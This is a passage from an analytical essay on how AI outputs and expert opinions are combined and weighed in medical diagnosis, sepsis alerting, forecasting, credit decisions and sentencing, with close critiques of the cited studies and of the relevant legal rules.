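The rejector assigns each case before the expert looks at it, so the expert reviews only some cases, but the rejector can't use anything that only the expert knows. A radiologist may remember that a patient had tuberculosis years ago and be almost certain that a shadow on the scan is a scar. If the data don't include that history, the rejector can use only the radiologist's average accuracy on similar scans, and may keep a case that it should have passed to the radiologist. Combining the radiologist's opinion with the algorithm's output avoids this problem, because the opinion is already one of the inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a rejector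 that could predict exactly when an expert would be right might need so much of the expert's knowledge that the expert would become unnecessary.

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues applied deferral to medicine with CoDoC, a system that learns when to use an AI model's reading and when to use the clinicians'. In breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives and missed no more cancers than the British practice of having two people read each mammogram and a third settle disputes. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so this result doesn't come from clinical use.

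### A model told not to vote

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) relies on a language model's judgement instead of a formula to weigh the suggested diagnoses. The system questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. From the tenth turn, one language model plays nine specialists and a general physician, each of whom proposes three diagnoses. A separate program uses a medical database to suggest diseases that match the symptoms. The language model then reviews both sets of suggestions and selects the final diagnoses. Its prompt includes the instructions "Do not simply merge or vote between the two lists" and "Trust the clinical evidence over source agreement".

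Unlike a formula with fixed weights, this kind of language model aggregator can give a cardiologist more weight on a heart case, or reject a popular diagnosis because one test result rules it out. But its weighting is implicit, and it estimates the sources' confidence scores itself.

With GPT-4o, the full system was right in 57.4% of 4,421 cases, compared with 47.1% for a simpler version in which one model asked the questions and another gave the diagnoses. GPT-4o scored 66.8% when it received the whole case at the start. Much of the improvement over the simpler version came from better questions and from summarising the conversation before diagnosis, so the 10.3-point gain doesn't measure the value of the aggregator.

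Adding the panel of specialists alone lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.1%. The panel members, all the same model reading the same conversation, repeated one another's diagnoses, which raised the aggregator's confidence and made it end consultations too early. Adding the database alone lowered accuracy to 51.7%, and Sanghvi and colleagues found that the aggregator gave the database's suggestions too much weight. Both parts helped in the full system, however, where removing the panel lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and removing the database lowered it by 1.4.

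The gains were smaller with other models, at 2.3 points for Grok-4.1 and 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the 988 cases from published reports, both models were more than five points less accurate with the full system than with the simple one. Sanghvi and colleagues didn't compare the aggregator with a weighted vote on the same lists of diagnoses, so it is unclear whether telling the model not to vote made it more accurate than a weighted vote.

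## Sepsis alerts, clinic checks and tumour boards in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from written cases, stored images or a simulated plant. Researchers have published results from live care for two related systems, a sepsis alert in San Diego and a program that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi. Neither uses a language model to weigh an algorithm's output against a clinician's opinion. Assistants for tumour boards, the meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment, come closer, but their developers have tested their other functions.

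### Sepsis alerts in San Diego

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment improves survival. Emergency departments at the University of California San Diego used COMPOSER, a neural network that calculates an hourly risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. It predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, but most of its alarms were false. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to read the clinicians' notes when the score was uncertain (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025).

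The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, follows a fixed routing rule:

- Above 0.75, the system alerts a nurse without consulting the language model.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the notes, and the system alerts the nurse only if they support sepsis.
- Below 0.5, the system does nothing.

In the middle band, the model doesn't diagnose anything. It answers yes or no to whether the notes show each of about 50 signs, such as fever, low urine output or a suspicion of bacterial infection. It answers three times, and the program keeps the majority answer. A formula then ranks 19 conditions, namely severe sepsis and 18 that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism:

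probability of a condition ∝ how common it is × how often each sign found occurs in it

The nurse gets an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most probable conditions and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The weighting is explicit. The decision depends only on the algorithm's score when that score is high, and on the notes when it falls in the middle band, where 0.51 counts the same as 0.74. Treating these scores alike wastes less information than it seems to, because the share of alarms that were right hardly changed across the band. The formula multiplies the signs as if they were independent, so it can double-count fever and a fast pulse, which often occur together in an infection. Shashikumar and colleagues tuned the formula's numbers on patients from September 2023, which may have corrected for some of the double-counting.

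Two tests ran the system on later patients. The retrospective test used stored records from October to December 2023. The prospective test ran on 754 emergency visits as they happened in May and June 2024, but in silent mode, so no nurse saw an alert. The *predictive value* is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Test | System | Sensitivity | Predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
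|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Retrospective | With the language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Prospective | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Prospective | With the language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

At the prospective rates, a full 20-bed unit would have about 16 false alarms a day without the model and 4 with it. The system caught the same share of sepsis cases either way. Both tests included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivities leave out any septic patient who never scored that high.

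The table may undercount false alarms. Severe sepsis triggers an alert if it ranks in the top five, but the researchers counted a false positive only if it ranked first. A patient without sepsis for whom it ranked third could therefore set off an alert that doesn't appear in the table.

Two physicians on the research team also reviewed 50 of the false positives and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so those 31 alerts might still have been useful.

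The researchers also tested a simpler version, the most relevant comparison for an aggregator, which skipped the formula and asked Mixtral directly whether the patient had sepsis. Retrospective sensitivity fell from 72.1% to 34.4%, and the predictive value was 35.1%. The model was much more useful for finding facts in the notes than for judging whether those facts indicated sepsis. Mixtral is an old and fairly weak model, so a current one might do far better with the direct question.

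Clinicians began to see alerts from the combined system in August 2024. A conference abstract, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), compares the following eight months with the 20 months before. The share of alerts to which clinicians responded "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, a larger drop than the earlier trend predicted. The median time to antibiotics went from 140 to 112 minutes, not a significant change. The abstract gives no figures for deaths. An earlier study linked the introduction of COMPOSER itself to a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis.

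The fall in dismissals is weaker evidence than it looks. In the middle band, the system alerts only when the notes already record a suspicion of bacterial infection, and the clinicians who respond to the alert often wrote those notes. They would be less likely to dismiss an alert that repeats their own suspicion, even if it gave them no new information.

The increase in monthly alerts is also puzzling, because the silent test implied that the total should fall by more than half. According to the abstract, there were 2,539 alerts in the first period and 1,978 in the second, or about 127 a month before the change and 247 after it. Busier departments, a different way of counting, or the false positives that the earlier tests left out might explain the increase. After the change, clinicians dismissed a smaller share of alerts, but at these rates they probably dismissed more each month.

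### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen showed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told this story to NPR and said that without the advice she would have sent him home (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026).

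The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o. It receives what the officer types into the patient's record, without the patient's name or other identifiers, and returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Green means it found no problem, and red means a critical concern. The officer decides what to do. AI Consult has no separate diagnostic algorithm, so it can compare the officer's opinion only with its own assessment of the case.

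*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a generative AI decision support tool in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

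The trial did not show that patients benefited. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

NPR reported this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment could change the result this much because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585.

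The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% greater with the tool. The result for treatment plans was similar. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

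Officers could improve their notes without giving better care, by copying the tool's suggestions into the record. The trial found no significant difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's choice about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Since most of the advice was good, officers probably missed useful corrections in many of these cases. Finding out why officers disregarded so much of the advice might therefore help patients more than improving it.

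A green signal is harder to interpret because GPT-4o receives the officer's diagnosis along with the symptoms. The same arrangement led to content steering in the trial with 70 physicians, so some green signals may repeat the officer's opinion instead of independently confirming it. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Tumour-board assistants

A tumour board combines a radiologist's reading of the scans, a pathologist's report, genetic results and treatment guidelines. Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator divides this work among separate AI agents, and a coordinating agent decides which to call. Clinicians talk to the agents in a group chat. If the radiology and pathology agents disagreed, the coordinator would have to report the conflict or resolve it.

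The published evaluation, *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025), tested only the agent that summarises a patient's history. It compared the agent's summaries of 71 cancer patients' records with the summaries clinicians had presented to real tumour boards. The agent included 94% of the most important facts at least in part. On a stricter measure, it scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.66 when given a generic prompt. Another language model did the scoring, and its judgments about whether a text supported a fact matched those of medically trained reviewers 88% of the time.

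These results matter for weighting because a finding left out of the summary can't influence the decision. But readers may overlook important facts in a long summary, and the agent's summaries contained 4,322 facts, compared with 1,573 in the clinicians'. Blondeel and colleagues did not test the agents working together or compare the agents' recommendations with the boards' decisions.

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, tested a system closer to an aggregator. They gave GPT-4 image classifiers that predict from a slide of tumour tissue whether the cancer has certain mutations. Other tools measured tumours on scans and searched medical guidelines and a database of cancer mutations. The model received a patient's history and a set of questions, chose which tools to call, and wrote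 recommendations.

The 20 cases were simulated. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required (87.5%). Four medical experts judged 223 of its 245 statements correct, 16 wrong and 6 harmful. The agent supplied 87.2% of the answers that the experts expected, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 without the tools. These percentages measure how complete the answers were, although the abstract describes the difference as a gain in decision-making accuracy. GPT-4 alone could not analyse the images, so it was bound to leave a lot out. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a later review, concludes that the test shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness.

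None of these figures measures how the agent weighs a tool's result against a clinician's report. Two cases give some indication, because the mutation in the patient's description conflicted with the tool's result. The agent pointed out both conflicts, recommended a genetic test and set out treatments for each possible result. That is probably the best response when a further test can settle the question. But two cases are too few to show how reliably the agent detects conflicts, or what it would do if no further test were available.

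Real tumour boards often settle disagreements by finding a missing fact. For *OpenTumorBoard*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 611 cases from YouTube recordings of board meetings. In one case, a specialist proposed giving more radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been. The board dropped the idea when the radiation oncologist found that the patient had already received 71.8 gray there. Giving each specialist's opinion a fixed weight would not have produced this result, because the decision depended on the earlier dose, not on who reported it.

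Li and colleagues then gave 14 models the case summaries and slides and had each one simulate a whole meeting. Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to the real boards' conclusions, with an average score of 2.78 out of 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower. A language model assigned the scores, and nobody has yet checked them against clinicians' judgments. The benchmark also doesn't record how the patients fared, so a conclusion that differs from the board's isn't necessarily worse. Because the models played every specialist, the scores are weak evidence of how well they would combine real specialists' opinions.

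### When tools contradict each other

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, documented cases in which a model left a conflict unresolved. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 315 cases with images, taken from medical exams and textbooks, and let it search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators. Three physicians reviewed its reasoning and rejected it in 50 cases.

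| Main reason for rejecting the reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning or overthinking | 21 |
| Misapplied evidence from a search | 15 |
| Misread or invented image findings | 10 |
| Unresolved contradiction between tools | 4 |

In one example of a contradiction, a clinical calculator indicates that a patient is at high risk, while a guideline search recommends conservative management. These results may not conflict, because a calculator estimates how likely something is and a guideline recommends what to do about it. For instance, a patient's calculated risk of stroke may be high enough to justify a blood thinner, while a guideline advises against one because the patient recently bled into the brain. The calculator and the guideline can both be right. A model that averaged them into "moderate risk" would misstate the danger and still leave open whether to give the drug. The model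 needs to identify what each tool estimates or recommends before weighing their outputs.

The low rate of four cases in 315 probably understates the problem. The physicians were looking for reasoning they could not trust, and they might have accepted a smooth explanation from a model that had silently ignored one of two conflicting results. They also ranked o3's final answer against those of two other models, and put it first in 49 of the 205 cases (23.9%) where it was wrong. This shows that visible tool calls did not reliably expose errors, although a physician who ranked an answer first of three would not necessarily have acted on it.

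Recording conflicts in a fixed format could make them harder to miss. *TumorBoard* (2026), a design for brain-tumour cases, requires each agent's message to list its claims, the evidence for them and any claims they contradict. The shared record also stores the period for which each fact is valid, so a pathology report that a later genetic test has replaced appears as out of date rather than as a conflicting source. Somebody still has to decide between two current results that can't both be true.

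### A verdict that repeats the classifier

In DiagnoLLM, the Alzheimer's system whose reports often omitted the key features, the language model always agreed with the classifier, so there were no visible contradictions. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the classifier's probability of disease and the five features that had influenced it most. They then asked the model to decide for itself whether the patient had the disease, and to give reasons and next steps. One patient's report gives a probability of 0.83, followed by a final decision of Alzheimer's disease.

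That decision matched the classifier's in all 60 reports that three experts rated, and the experts found a coherent justification in only 17.5% of their ratings. One report for a physician gave the patient's age as the only reason, although other features had mattered more. A doctor who treats the decision as a second opinion that confirms the probability is therefore counting the same finding twice.

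The model might have been able to improve on the classifier in some cases. Xu and colleagues also compared the model with the classifier on cases chosen to be difficult, apparently without showing the model the classifier's answer. When patients had unusually extreme values, the model was right in 88.0% of cases and the classifier in 61.3%. When Alzheimer's patients had a genetic measurement whose sign seemed to point away from the disease, the model was right in only 38.7% and the classifier in 89.2%. The paper describes each set as 100 cases, which can't produce fractions of a percent, so the exact figures are doubtful. A useful aggregator would overrule the classifier on the first kind of case and defer to it on the second, but DiagnoLLM's model never overruled it in the rated reports.

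## Market forecasts and credit decisions

Combined judgments are easier to check in market forecasting than in lending. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of an interest-rate cut next month will soon know whether the cut happened, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Without that feedback, nobody can learn from experience how much weight each opinion should get.

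### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. It estimates the probability of events in politics, economics and technology, in four steps:

1. Ten language model agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability with its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, looks for points on which the ten disagree and runs further searches to settle them.
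3. The supervisor proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. If that confidence is high, the system uses the new probability. Otherwise it uses the plain average of the ten.
4. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The supervisor is an aggregator, although its sources are other language model runs and not human analysts.

The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*:

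(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

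| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.1182 or 0.1199, in two comparisons |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches, then changes the average only if confident | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

A supervisor that simply read the forecasts and judged their merits was less accurate than the plain average, consistent with Dawes's finding that equal weights did better. Alur and colleagues concluded from its written reasoning that it gave too much weight to outliers.

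The supervisor that could search beat the average by only 0.0015. The two scores for a single agent differ by 0.0017, so this advantage could be chance. The extra searches also gave the supervisor new evidence, so its gain doesn't show that it weighed the ten opinions well.

The largest improvement came from the formula in the last step, a correction called Platt scaling:

log (final odds) = √3 × log (initial odds)

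The formula turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, and 30% into 19%. If events forecast at 70% happened 70% of the time, the formula would make the forecasts worse, raising the average score on those questions from 0.210 to 0.223. It helped here because the models were too cautious, often giving something like 60% when 85% would have been right. The full system also scored 0.1076, so it isn't clear the supervisor added anything once the formula was in place.

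Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from the system's score. The system still scored slightly better when the researchers applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts too.

### Combining the forecast with the market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Alur and colleagues took 322 markets, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and asked about each one at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions. The market price scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, where lower scores are better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either alone.

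A less accurate forecaster can help in this way if its errors differ from the market's. In the invented example below, both events happen.

| | Market | Model | Two thirds market, one third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for event A (score) | 60% (0.160) | 80% (0.040) | 67% (0.111) |
| Forecast for event B (score) | 90% (0.010) | 50% (0.250) | 77% (0.054) |
| Average score | 0.085 | 0.145 | 0.083 |

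The two-thirds weight is close to the study's regression estimate, which was 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the forecaster. The 95% interval for the forecaster's weight was 0.12 to 0.47, so the forecaster probably contributed something. However, the five questions about each market share one outcome, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,610 questions.

On another 76 questions, the forecaster scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the combination 0.079, so averaging in the market price made the forecast slightly worse. The forecaster had probably already used the price, in which case averaging it in counted it twice. The forecaster's score matches that of a version with the market price in its prompt, while a version without the price scored 0.085.

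When the prompt includes the market price, the language model determines how much weight the price gets, and the result depended on what other information the model had. Without a news search, a model given the price scored 0.103, worse than the price alone at 0.096. Kim found the same kind of shortfall in the chemical plant. With a news search, the model scored better than the price alone.

In tests on past events, a search can turn up an article that reveals the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results and had little effect on the scores. They also ran a live test in August 2025. They sampled markets over one week, and 64 of these had closed by August 26. On those 64, the forecaster scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show which was better, but it took less than two weeks to collect. When a new model replaces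 the old one, a forecasting team can learn new weights almost as quickly.

### A credit score and a loan officer's note

A lender could use a language model in a similar way. Suppose an applicant has a low credit score because she missed several payments two years ago. The loan officer writes that she was ill at the time, has been back at work for 18 months and has paid her rent on time since. The model receives the score, the note and the application, and recommends whether to approve the loan.

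The best reason to combine a loan officer's note with a credit score is that the note may contain information the score leaves out. But if the officer saw the score before writing, a note that expresses doubt about the borrower may only repeat what the score showed. A language model can also give more weight to a reasoned argument than to a bare claim, so a well-written note might outweigh a three-digit score even if the note predicts repayment less well.

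To learn how much weight to give the score and the officer's opinion, the bank would need to know which was right when they disagreed in the past. Suppose the bank lends whenever the score is high enough, whatever the officer's opinion, and the two disagree about 200 applicants.

| Disagreement | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Does the bank see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favours the loan, officer opposes it | 100 | 94 | 6 | Yes |
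| Score opposes the loan, officer favours it | 100 | 96 | 4 | No |

The loan officer is right for 102 of the 200 applicants and the credit score for 98. But the bank's records cover only the 100 applicants who got loans, and among them the score is right 94 times and the officer six. The formula that Zöller and colleagues used for diagnoses, which favors sources that are right when others are wrong, would give the score a weight of 48 and the officer a weight of 4. If the bank knew all 200 outcomes, the score's weight would be 50 and the officer's 52.

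The error costs the bank money. If the bank breaks even when 95% of such loans are repaid, it should follow the officer whenever the officer and the score disagree, but under the learned weights it follows the score. Collecting more records doesn't help, because the bank still can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If the officer had decided who got loans, the weights would instead overrate the officer, who would look almost infallible.

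A language model trained on these records would pick up the same bias. Leaving the records out of training avoids this, but the bank then can't use them to check whether the model's implicit weighting is any better.

One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the bank would normally refuse. In the example, about 370 loans to people whom only the officer favours would be enough to estimate their repayment rate to within 2 percentage points, and about 15 of those loans would default. A cheaper option is to look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but this covers only those who found another lender, and their loans may have had different terms.

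### When a score counts as a decision

In Europe, how heavily a lender may rely on a credit score is a legal question as well as a statistical one. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

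The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in general terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and pointed out that its clients made the decisions.

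The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court reached this conclusion because a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Involving a person at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that people may have been involved, but they were following the scores. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

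Neither the lender nor SCHUFA used a language model to combine the score with anything else. If a bank's staff received the score through a language model, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the legal result would depend on how the bank used the model.

| What happens at the bank | Probable position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| The model recommends refusal for almost every low score, and staff follow it | The score is still an automated decision by the credit agency |
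| The model often departs from the score, and staff almost always follow the model | The model's recommendation is the automated decision |
| Staff examine the file and often overrule the model | A human makes the decision, so Article 22 probably doesn't apply |

The middle case is the least certain. The bank could argue that the decision isn't "solely" automated, because the loan officer's note was one of the inputs. An applicant could reply that the officer only supplied information, and that the model determined how much weight it carried. The applicant seems to have the better argument if the officer can't change the outcome after the model has produced its recommendation.

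To find out which case applies, a bank should measure how often the model recommends refusal for applicants with low scores, because the CJEU's reasoning depended on what happens to them. The model's overall rate of agreement with the score can be misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have low scores, and the model recommends refusal for 60 of them and approval for 98% of the others. It agrees with the score 94% of the time, yet recommends approval for 40% of the applicants with low scores. Even a high refusal rate among these applicants doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, since a weak application may have both a low score and a discouraging note. The bank can test this by running the same application again with a higher score.

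### Explaining an implicit weight

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a person affected by an automated credit check must be told. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after such a check by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, partly because she couldn't tell from it how the agency had arrived at her score.

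A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive at least her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

The CJEU required the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but not to hand over its algorithm. The court described the aim as enabling the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that if a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

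A lender that combines the score and the officer's opinion with an explicit formula could meet this standard fairly easily. It could tell the applicant that the score counted for two thirds and the officer's rating for one third, and that her total fell below the threshold. A lender whose language model weighs the two implicitly has no weights to report. It could pass on the model's written rationale, but if the rationale leaves out what changed the answer, as in the imaging audit, it could be easy to understand and still fail to describe the principles applied.

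In its judgment, the CJEU also accepted that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender using a language model can test this by changing one input at a time and running the application again. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the lender would have to run each version several times.

The gap that worried the German court could still reopen if the lender uses a model to combine the agency's score with other evidence. The agency could argue that the lender therefore no longer draws strongly on its score. The lender could explain how the model used the score, but not why the score was low. An applicant whose score was low because of a wrong record needs both explanations.

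### US guidance for banks

US banks long relied on SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 on testing and controlling the models behind their decisions. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance recommends that banks validate a model, normally before its first use, and compare its outputs with what later happened. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

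A footnote in the regulators' model risk management guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit score but not a language model that can override it, which the bank's own risk management has to cover instead. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that the exclusion does not exempt banks from the general expectations on them, and notes that the regulators plan to ask for comments on generative AI. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

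The guidance recommends comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgment. This would be a good test of a formula that includes a loan officer's opinion, but, as noted above, it can't cover refused applicants, because they have no outcomes.

One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), partly filled this gap in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence", and lists credit decisions among the uses to examine. The OCC suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier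 than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

This is a sensible way to grade an aggregator, but whether it works depends on what staff do with the drafts. If the loan officer signs whatever the model writes, the model is in effect making the decision, even though it looks low-risk because it only drafts a recommendation. The framework is also not binding. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it sets no new expectations for banks and only indicates what examiners may consider. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have published their own examination questions and risk tiers.

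### Reasons for refusing credit

The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the OCC's framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The objection has some force, because examiners are best placed to notice a model whose stated reasons are wrong. However, the duty to give reasons comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged.

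Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern reasons for refusal.

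The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If a lender refuses a loan because of the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from that person's assessment. If the score falls in a grey area and a person refuses the loan after reviewing the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

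These rules assume that the lender can tell which stage the applicant failed. A language model that reads the score and the officer's note together has no separate stages, so the lender would have to work out the reasons by changing the inputs. Suppose the model still recommends refusal when the lender substitutes a high score, but recommends approval when the lender removes the officer's doubt about the applicant's income. That doubt is a principal reason for the refusal. If either change alone leads to approval, the lender should probably give reasons from both the score and the note.

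The CFPB's amendments make accurate reasons for credit decisions more important. One amendment removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. A model's implicit weighting could produce such results, for example if officers write longer and warmer notes about applicants who resemble them and the model rewards the extra detail. The stated reasons may be one of the few signs of this that an applicant sees. Outsiders will also have less data on refusals, because the CFPB has dropped denial reasons from the information it will collect on small-business loans, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

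## Risk scores, expert evidence and case summaries in courts and tribunals

Like a lender, a judge passing sentence often has both an algorithm's score and the opinion of an officer who has met the person. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such a score, provided it did not determine the outcome. It is hard to tell whether a score determined a sentence even when the judge reads the score directly, and it would be harder if a language model had worked the score into a written summary.

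### What *Loomis* allows

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a presentence report, in which an officer describes the offender's history and circumstances. The report had scores attached from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a person's information with that of a similar group (*Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, ABA Journal). COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge cited this result and sentenced him to six years in prison.

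Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its developer, Northpointe, kept the method secret, so he could not challenge its accuracy, and because a prediction based on a group was not an individual assessment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when assessing whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it cannot be the deciding factor, and they must explain what else independently supports the sentence.

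The court also ordered written warnings to accompany the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, published by Today's General Counsel, the warnings must state that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin. These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but don't indicate how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted sentencing judges to record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant.

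The majority accepted that in Loomis's case the score's "use was not determinative", because the sentencing judge had explained that other independent factors supported that use (ruling republished by California Courts, 2024). In a concurring opinion, a justice stressed that the judge mentioned the score only "in passing", and distinguished considering a score from relying on it (Cetient, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*).

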